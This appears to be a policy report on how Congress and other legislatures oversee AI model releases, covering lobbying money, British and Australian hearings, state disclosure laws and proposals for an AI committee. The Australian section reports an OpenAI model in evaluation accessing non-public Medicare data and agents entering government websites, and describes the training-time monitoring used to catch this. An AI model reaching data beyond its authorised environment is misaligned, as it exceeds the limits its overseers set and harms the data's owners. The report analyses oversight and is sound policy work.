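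For release decisions, the theory implies that industry help makes some kinds of legislative work easier than others. A member who wants to write a preemption bill can get a draft, supporting research and a list of likely allies from the companies that would benefit. A member who wants to find the results missing from OpenAI's system card cannot expect the same help from OpenAI. A competitor such as Anthropic might help with that, but might be less helpful about its own security incidents. Nonprofits that want stricter rules also give their allies this kind of help, and some rely on donors with a stake in AI.

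Hall and Deardorff offer a theory but do not measure how much members' work changes. The theory fits the shortage of technical staff in Congress, since an office with its own specialist has less need for a lobbyist's expertise. It also implies that members can be sincere, take no improper gifts and still spend most of their time on questions that developers want them to ask.

### Money and the House Democratic commission

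In December 2025, House Democrats set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Gold reported that it would develop policy expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer serve on it with Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Pallone and Lofgren are in line to chair those committees in January. The commission is a party body and cannot issue subpoenas.

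The Lever's review, as reported by Truthout, found support from both networks. A Public First super PAC spent $1.6 million to help Foushee defeat a progressive challenger in her March primary. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer in April although he had no primary opponent, and Public First Action praised him in television advertisements. Conway, then a backer of Leading the Future, and his wife gave $44,000 to Lofgren's fundraising committee and $14,000 directly to her campaign.

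Foushee and Gottheimer were already on the commission when the networks supported them, so the money is unlikely to have won them their places. Donors may have rewarded them for holding a post the donors valued, as in Powell and Grimmer's study, or the support may have helped Foushee keep her seat. Lofgren represents a California district and has long been close to the technology industry, so Conway's gift is weak evidence that money changed her views.

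The members' public positions do not follow a simple pattern either. Lieu co-sponsored a bill in July that would require developers to be able to shut down a model that goes out of control. After the election, Foushee promised to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Public First wants these too, and they could produce evidence that Congress needs. A harder test would be whether Foushee pressed Anthropic to say how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments, a question it left unanswered in August.

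Some members of Congress backed by the Leading the Future network have supported oversight efforts. The network supported Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as a "proven legislative champion", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He is also the only Republican sponsor of the bill to revive Congress's technology office. The network endorsed Sam Liccardo, one of the House Democrats who asked Commerce in June for the legal basis of the Fable 5 controls. Neither action was likely to offend AI donors, because more technical advice could help the industry's friends as well as its critics, and Liccardo's letter challenged a government restriction on a developer. A demand for OpenAI's internal logs would be stronger evidence of a member's independence.

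### Remedies and their problems

On 5 November, two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, about who should chair committees that handle AI. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that they wanted chairs who support binding rules, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from the technology industry's super PACs. In the letter, they named the super PAC Leading the Future. Neither leader had commented when Bolden wrote.

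Super PAC money is hard to refuse because a super PAC cannot legally give it to a candidate, who therefore has nothing to return. She can ask the super PAC to stop and criticise it if it continues, but it remains free to buy the advertisements. If leaders barred anyone a super PAC had supported from chairing a committee, a super PAC could block a likely chair it disliked by advertising on her behalf. A workable pledge to refuse industry support would cover things a member controls, such as direct donations from developers' executives, joint fundraising and requests for outside help.

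The groups' other two conditions concern policy and would favour chairs who agree with the groups. That is legitimate politics, but it does not make a chair independent. A chair with firm views may investigate harder, but a developer could more easily dismiss the findings as partisan. Any condition on money should also apply to Public First. Otherwise Democrats could exclude a member for taking help from OpenAI's president and promote one who took help from a network half funded by Anthropic.

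Recusal would be a narrower remedy. A chair who had received substantial help from a developer's executives, or from a network they fund, could let another member lead any investigation of that company and its direct competitors. The committee would still have her expertise on other subjects. But the two networks together supported about 65 candidates, so a low threshold for recusal might disqualify many of the members who know most about AI, while a high one would encourage donors to stay just below it. The House and Senate would also have to decide whether unrequested advertising counts. If it does, a donor could sabotage an investigation by running ads in support of the chair to force her recusal.

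Better disclosure would help voters and other legislators judge a conflict of interest. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden their real suppliers by paying them through shell companies. The complaint concerns spending, but the larger gap is that neither network's nonprofit has to name its donors. Opponents of donor disclosure object that supporters of unpopular causes could face harassment. Requiring only large donors to be named would reduce that risk. But disclosure would not prevent influence, since donors can fund attacks openly, as they did against Bores.

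Congress could also publish its contacts with developers. Before a hearing about a release, a committee could list the companies and advocacy groups that had met its members or senior staff, and any that had supplied draft questions. This would address access and lobbying directly, and a committee could do it without a new campaign finance law. The committee would have to protect whistleblowers, who might otherwise stay away. Lobbyists might also take their questions to members outside the committee instead.

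Limits on super PAC spending would address the source of the problem, but the Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech. To impose them, Congress would need a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court. Defenders of the present rules also fairly point out that a limit would have restricted Public First as well as Leading the Future, and left Bores with less help against his better-known opponents.

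More independent staff would make Congress less dependent on lobbyists without restricting anyone's speech. But extra staff would not help much if a committee chair chose not to investigate, so Congress could make some steps automatic, such as notice of each restriction on a model and yearly checks of randomly chosen releases. A donor would then have to persuade Congress to change a public rule, which is much harder to do quietly than persuading one chair to leave a company alone.

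## How do US states and other parliaments oversee model releases?

Senator Hawley could not get OpenAI to attend his hearing on 30 September 2026. Within two weeks, committees of the Australian and British parliaments had questioned its executives in public. Several US states have instead passed laws that make developers disclose safety information. None of these legislatures is known to have changed a decision to release a model.

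| Legislature | Technical help of its own | Access to test results | Power to summon developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | A small science office | What UK AISI, ministers and developers share | Strong on paper, weak in practice |
| Australian Parliament | Library researchers | What witnesses offer | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| European Parliament | A panel that commissions studies | No right under the AI Act | None over companies |
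| German Bundestag | A technology assessment office | None of its own | Strong in a formal inquiry, weak abroad |
| California legislature | Committee staff, with outside experts | Public reports, and incident summaries from 2027 | Subpoena |

### Britain's testers and its Parliament

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has written short, neutral briefings for both chambers of the British Parliament since 1989. It can explain concepts such as jailbreaks to MPs, but it does not test models.

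UK AISI tests frontier models. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from Australian campaigners who wanted a similar body. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the institute focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves bias and free speech to others.

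AISI depends on developers to hand over their models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October that it does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the system was voluntary for now.

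In 2024 AISI could not get access to some developers' models before release, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused access. A minister later told the Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When an opposition leader raised the report in the Commons, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered in general terms about risks to national security (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). MPs therefore learned that a model had been withheld from a newspaper, two years after the committee had asked ministers to announce such refusals. AISI has since regained access to major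 American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Most of the AISI findings that Parliament sees are public. The institute publishes results for some models and a regular report on trends, which DSIT says is not meant to make policy recommendations. No law requires it to send its unpublished results to a committee. MPs also hear from it through ministers. In November, Burnham read parts of a letter from AISI aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The quoted passages included no test results that MPs could use to check this conclusion.

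The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's July request for a meeting.

### What MPs got from the developers

The same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had more success with the companies. On 22 September it sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta ten questions on topics including mandatory safety tests and AISI's access to models and training data. It gave them a week to say whether they would attend a hearing and asked for written answers beforehand, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. All four companies attended on 13 October. Senior officials and four former employees turned whistleblowers also gave evidence.

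At the public hearing, Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment" (LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*). He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. To check his explanation, MPs would have needed to know how often the model should have refused and how often it did.

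OpenAI and Anthropic also told MPs how they would respond to a warning from AISI or the British intelligence agencies. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause a model's training or deployment or cancel its release, and Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. Both said they do not fully control models that run on other companies' infrastructure, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These statements are not binding, and the companies would decide what counts as convincing evidence, but MPs can now quote the statements if a company ignores a warning.

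Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wanted the hearing to expose differences between the companies. At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said that some rules should be mandatory, while Google DeepMind and Meta would not endorse a binding framework.

The House of Commons can formally order people in Britain to attend and to produce documents, but its penalties are weak. It last fined someone in 1666, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, refused repeated invitations in 2018. In October the companies voluntarily sent policy staff, who probably do not decide whether a model is ready for release.

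### Two British plans for a regulator

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both chambers, called for an AI bill on 14 September. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing British law applies mainly to organisations that use AI, and regulators can neither test a model before release nor prevent its release. The committee proposed a single regulator for all sectors that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that a single body would know enough about fields as different as healthcare and law.

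Several regulators also told the committee they preferred a coordinating body to a single regulator. The head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said money was the greatest obstacle. Her budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A new regulator with strong powers would also struggle on a frozen budget. But the regulators' evidence was mostly about discrimination and similar harms, for which laws already exist, and more money would not let any of them block a frontier model.

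Byrne's committee proposed keeping the tester and the regulator separate. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models and of any power to stop an unsafe release. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator could demand independent checks, pause training or forbid deployment (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Developers may speak more freely to AISI's scientists if those scientists cannot punish them. Parliament could also question ministers about the risk limit, AISI about its measurements and the regulator about the resulting decision.

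The government has made few commitments so far. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

British legislation would not apply to decisions made in Washington either. After the US restricted some models in the summer, MPs warned that Britain might lose access to critical technology at an ally's whim (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). The MPs could question British ministers about the consequences, but not the US officials who had imposed the restrictions.

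### Australia's hearing on the Medicare breach

Australia's opposition proposed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and the government backed the proposal in August 2026, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026). A serious incident soon arose for the committee to investigate.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model looking for answers during an evaluation accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Sam Altman declined to appear before the committee and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

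Kwon apologised on 6 October. He said the delay occurred because staff had wanted to establish the facts first, and had treated the breach as a technical matter to settle with their technical counterparts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

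OpenAI also told the committee that it now monitored models in real time during training, and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in a forbidden way. Because of this, Kwon said, the company had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and it now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to keep models' behaviour in line with what people intend. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would accept mandatory incident reporting.

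This was more than any congressional committee had obtained from OpenAI in public. The members' best questions were about who knew what and when, and required little technical expertise. But the members had to take the answers largely on trust. Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, and the committee could not repeat the search. The hearing also concerned a model in testing, so it did not examine any release decision.

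Six days later, the committee sent the prime minister advice ahead of its final report. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government promised a law that would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties" (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The government has not yet said which models the law would cover or when it would begin.

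It is hard to tell how much of this the committee caused. The government had commissioned its own review of the breach and accepted all 18 of that review's recommendations. It has not released the full review, and the prime minister suggested that this was for national security reasons (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). An adviser in the prime minister's office had also marked up the committee's letter before the committee sent it, writing "fine" beside some passages. David Pocock, an independent senator, said the committee's work was serving a political purpose, but the committee's two chairs, one from each main party, insisted that it was independent (The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026)). If the government helped shape advice it later followed, its quick response is weaker evidence of parliamentary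 influence than it seems from the dates.

An earlier Senate committee had much less effect. It finished its report on AI in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) published its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later.

The new committee's final report contains 46 recommendations. It recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to the companies and limiting the use of compulsory incident reports to punish the company that files them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties. The report also recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An earlier inquiry had recommended a permanent joint committee to provide "continuous" oversight, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*.

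### The European Union and Germany

The European Union has the strongest legal power over releases of any government discussed here. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that follows the Act's voluntary code of practice sends the office a safety report on each of its most advanced models.

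The Act gives the European Parliament no right to see these reports. Members can question the Commission in writing or at hearings, and can ask for confidential material under an agreement between the two institutions. Parliament also votes on the Commission's budget. It can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but that is too drastic a response to one disputed model. In 2024, members of two committees formed a working group to monitor how the Commission was applying the Act.

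The European Parliament cannot compel a company to testify. In 2024, it withdrew the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company repeatedly failed to send witnesses to discuss conditions in its warehouses. An AI developer would probably rather lose its badges than hand over sensitive test results.

Staffing limits the AI Office too. The Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, who also promote AI and support research. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions that governments struggle to provide. It adds that the Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could delay action when an agent causes harm. A member of the European Parliament investigating such a case might first have to find out which body was responsible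 for enforcement.

The European Parliament gets technical advice from its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The panel's members are politicians, who choose subjects and commission studies from outside researchers. The panel can help legislators write or revise a law like the AI Act, but it has no laboratory and no access to unreleased models.

The German Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment works in a similar way. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run it under contract since 1990, so the parliament can draw on a large scientific staff without employing it. The committee responsible for research requested the office's study of generative AI, which the office completed quickly by synthesising published research. The study explained how language models work and how they might affect education, work and public debate. The committee discussed it at a public hearing in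 April 2023.

### Disclosure laws in US states

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the legislature's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of outside academics to advise him. The legislature drew on their report for much of the expertise behind SB 53, which Newsom signed into law in September 2025.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months,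 and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days.

Legislators can read the published documents at the same time as the public. From 2027 the emergency office must also send them an anonymised, combined summary of incidents each year. It may forward individual reports but does not have to. A member might therefore learn that a serious incident had happened without learning which company was responsible.

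The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers cases where loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the company might not have had to report a similar breach in California.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Legislatures in at least three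 states have now passed frontier AI laws, including Illinois with SB 315, but Congress could override all of them.

Two other California bills concern outside auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The bill resembles the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under that plan, developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a higher standard of care would not be liable under tort law when customers misused their models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

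Ball argues that government regulators would adapt too slowly, and that several competing private certifiers could try different methods. He also prefers to oversee the company as a whole, because developers update their models almost weekly and a rule triggered by each new model can miss important changes. However, a developer may choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government being able to recognise a poor certifier. Legislators would also learn from a certificate only that a company had passed, without seeing the tests. For oversight, an audit law would need to give committees access to the auditor's findings, including any that the developer disputes.

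### What Congress could copy

Congress could hold a hearing like the British one without passing a new law. A committee chair can send several developers the same questions, publish their answers, and then call the companies, former employees and government testers to testify on the same day. It is harder for witnesses to be vague when they hear one another's evidence.

Committees could also send early advice during an inquiry, as Australia's did. The British government is expected to answer a committee's report within two months, and US agencies have 180 days to respond to recommendations from the Government Accountability Office. Congress could set a shorter limit for responses to recommendations about models. The long Australian delay suggests that missing the deadline should carry some penalty.

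Germany's most useful rule lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members force it to set up a committee of inquiry with power to summon witnesses. The US House could adopt a similar rule, which would have let Democrats investigate the Fable 5 controls in 2026 without Republican consent. But the new majority would have to give this power to its opponents, who could use it mainly to harass the government. Limiting the minority to one or two such inquiries per Congress would reduce that risk.

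Congress could adopt the states' duty to report incidents, but it should give committees the company names and the full reports in confidence. A federal law could also cover unauthorised access that causes no injury, which California's definition leaves out.

Other arrangements depend on a parliamentary system. Burnham had to face MPs in person, while a US president does not testify before committees and can veto their bills. A prime minister with a secure majority can also turn a committee's advice into law quickly. However, the government usually controls the majority on the committees that question it, and the marked-up letter in Australia shows how close a government and a committee can become. A congressional committee led by the president's opponents is not tied to the administration in this way.

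Congress also has legal reach that foreign parliaments lack. Altman could decline Australia's invitation without much legal risk because he and his company's records are in the United States, where Congress can subpoena both.

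## Should Congress have a committee dedicated to AI?

Several Democratic senators want Congress to create a committee for AI when their party takes control in January 2027. Only one of their published proposals mentions subpoenas, and none clearly includes the power to send a bill to the floor. Whether such a committee could investigate a release decision depends largely on details its supporters have not yet settled.

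### How committees divide AI today

Committees divide responsibility for AI mainly according to which agencies they oversee. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), a guide for congressional staff from a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules.

| Part of a release decision | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | Science | Commerce |
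| Export controls, as on Fable 5 | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| The NSA's choice of covered models | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| The federal cybersecurity agency's role | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| The White House science office's role in the GPT-5.6 rollout | Science | Commerce |

The House and Senate divide AI policy among their committees differently, so the House Foreign Affairs chair has to work with the Senate Banking chair on export controls. Within each chamber, no single committee has an obvious claim to all the evidence about a given model.

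Each committee also has to divide its time between AI and other issues. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, plans to investigate President Trump's cuts to federal research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her three priorities for legislation are AI, quantum technology and fusion.

A subject can also go unexamined when several committees share it. The House Intelligence Committee left the Nvidia interviews in favour of a classified session, but a Democratic spokesperson then said the committee's chairman had not yet formally requested one, according to International Business Times Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

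But dividing the work among committees also protects oversight, because one reluctant chair cannot block every inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley could investigate OpenAI through his own subcommittee without the agreement of Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handles most AI policy. The existing committees also know the agencies they oversee, and they can cooperate when they want to. Hendrix and Jackson report that in November the senior Democrats on four House committees jointly wrote to Trump to ask what he knew about Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent.

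The existing committees have also worked on AI legislation. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a bill that would give researchers more access to computing power. It also amended another bill to require CAISI to study trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. One committee can do this kind of work well, but an inquiry into the Fable 5 controls would need evidence from agencies that answer to several committees.

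### What the proposals specify

A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject. Not all select committees can issue subpoenas. Most can only recommend laws, while a committee with legislative jurisdiction receives bills, rewrites them and sends them to the floor.

| Proposal | Membership | Jurisdiction | Subpoenas | Role in lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben Gallego, Senate select committee | Bipartisan, with bipartisan leadership; no numbers announced | A long list, from national security to energy | Yes | Recommendations |
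| Ben Ray Luján, Senate select committee | Bipartisan; no numbers | No detailed jurisdiction | None reported | Recommendations |
| John Hickenlooper, Senate select committee | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chris Van Hollen, joint committee | Bipartisan, from both chambers | Broad challenges posed by AI | None reported | Would develop bills but leave existing committees their role |
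| House select panel | No published plan | No published plan | No published plan | No published plan |

Sen. Ruben Gallego wrote to the Senate's leaders on 9 September 2026 to urge them to establish a bipartisan select committee. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his plan is the most specific about the committee's powers. The committee would cover jobs, children, elections, privacy and electricity as well as national security, and could easily spend two years without examining a single model release.

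Luján followed on 24 September with a call for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and caucuses cannot replace an institution that builds up expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He also wanted the committee to bring in technical experts, MeriTalk reported.

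On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) asked the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to consider an AI committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. He did not say which powers it should have. He also wrote that it would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". Republicans could reasonably take that as a reason not to take part, and without them the committee's findings about a developer would be easier to dismiss.

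Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee that would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan bills. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that he would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment. International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that the joint committee would not take over the existing committees' legislative work. Van Hollen separately called for existing committees to carry out "critical oversight", so his joint committee might have little part in investigating releases.

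Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December and had not said whether he supported any of these plans. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries had declined in October to rule out a select panel, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither leader was known to have made a decision by 4 December.

The House could act sooner, because its majority can create a select committee in the rules package it adopts in January. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that such decisions will appear in that package. A Senate resolution to create a select committee can face a filibuster, so Democrats might need some Republican votes. Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee.

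### Why committee chairs object

Cruz, the outgoing chairman of Senate Commerce, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to an AP report carried by WFTV. Some incoming Democratic chairs share his concern. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted specifics, including which topics the new panel would cover. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse it. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, reported that incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a panel to protect their jurisdictions.

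Committee chairs have selfish reasons to defend their jurisdiction, since control of a subject brings attention, influence and donors. But a new panel could also duplicate their work. A developer might have to answer the same questions three times, or might use one inquiry as an excuse to delay another. Unless Congress increased staff budgets, the panel would probably recruit some of the existing committees' few technical aides.

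Supporters answer that the panel would coordinate the committees, and Luján wrote that it would "complement, not displace" their work. That addresses Cruz's complaint about losing jurisdiction, but a panel that cannot demand documents or settle disputes would need the cooperation of the chairs who opposed its creation. The House could get some coordination without a new panel. Its standing committees already send oversight plans to the Oversight Committee at the start of each Congress, and House leaders could ask them for one shared plan on frontier models, with a lead committee for each question.

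A similar dispute in 2018 ended in a weak committee. Democrats had just won the House, and some wanted a select committee on climate change. Frank Pallone, who was about to chair Energy and Commerce, objected that existing committees could do the work. Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the select committee in 2019 but gave it no power to issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. It published a report of more than 500 pages, which the other committees were free to ignore. Pallone is now in line to chair Energy and Commerce again.

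### The forums, the roadmap and the task force

Congress has already tried temporary bodies on AI. In 2023 Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, where senators met technology executives, researchers and advocates in private. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published the Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap*, in which they endorsed a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. AP reported the sum as spread over three years, but the roadmap gives it as an annual figure.

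A less noticed passage matters more for oversight. In it, the working group "encouraged" the executive branch to send Congress timely updates on its AI activities, including the results of studies, but officials had no duty to comply. Two years later, the administration finished its testing framework and kept the text secret.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that holding Schumer's AI meetings behind closed doors was a serious mistake. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, and had asked Schumer in 2023 to open the meetings. Executives got unusual access to senators, while the public could not assess the executives' claims. The Senate never released a comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg also say the secrecy helped stall bills on deceptive election material, privacy and high-risk AI, because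 neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well.

Their case about the failed bills is weaker. Republicans controlled the House at the time, and Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving negotiations. Public hearings didn't produce a law either. Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed licences for advanced AI, but Congress did not pass their plan.

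However, the missing record weakens oversight. A senator who wants to compare what a developer promised in 2023 with what it did in 2026 has no official transcript to consult. Hickok and Rotenberg point to the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings even though it dealt with national security. The commission also interviewed more than 1,200 people, mostly in private. An AI panel could likewise interview engineers and review classified results in closed sessions, and question executives about their decisions in public.

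The House created a bipartisan task force in early 2024, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Its report that December contained 89 recommendations. The task force found limited evidence for restricting open models, which anyone can download and run, and advised Congress to keep monitoring the risks, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The task force could not revisit that judgement as models changed after 2024, because Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene it, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. House Democrats set up their own commission instead.

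The task force did help members prepare to legislate. When the Science Committee took up its ten AI bills in 2026, Lofgren credited the task force with exploring AI's challenges in depth, in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement Full Committee Markup 10 AI Bills*. But the task force had no subpoena power, and it no longer existed by the time of the first disputed release decisions.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

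Congress once gave a single committee nearly complete control over its work on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the American nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber.

Most joint committees only study and report, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received all bills mainly about atomic energy. Its members could send the same text to the House and Senate, which left the chambers fewer differences to reconcile. The committee could issue subpoenas, hire technical experts and borrow staff from agencies. Its staff included engineers with clearance to read nuclear secrets. Most members of Congress outside the committee could not see that material, so they tended to defer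 to the committee.

The 1946 Act also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The commission had to volunteer information while members could still act on it, whereas a committee making an ordinary oversight request has to know what to ask for. In 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work, and required every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested.

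A dispute in 1956 showed the limits of this duty. A company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit, but the commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed their doubts to Congress. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, asked for the advisers' report, but the commission offered it only on condition that he keep it confidential. He refused, and the commission approved construction that August.

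The committee then used its power over legislation, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers to review reactor applications and publish their reports, and required public hearings before the commission granted a permit. The comparable case today would be a negative CAISI report on a model that officials had already decided to allow. A committee would benefit from a right to see the report, but it might also need the votes to change the rules afterwards.

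The main criticism of the atomic committee is that it became an advocate for nuclear power. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's *Government of the Atom* (1963) describes how it went beyond supervising the commission and helped set policy. Members pressed for more reactors, often faster than the executive wanted. The 1957 law that opened up safety reviews also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, became a member of the commission in 1962.

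There is strong evidence that the committee advocated for nuclear power, although it did not always side with private companies. In 1956 its Democrats backed a bill, opposed by private utilities, for the government to build reactors itself. They supported the technology more consistently than they supported the companies. The difference may not have mattered much for safety, since a committee that wants more reactors has a reason to avoid bad news about them.

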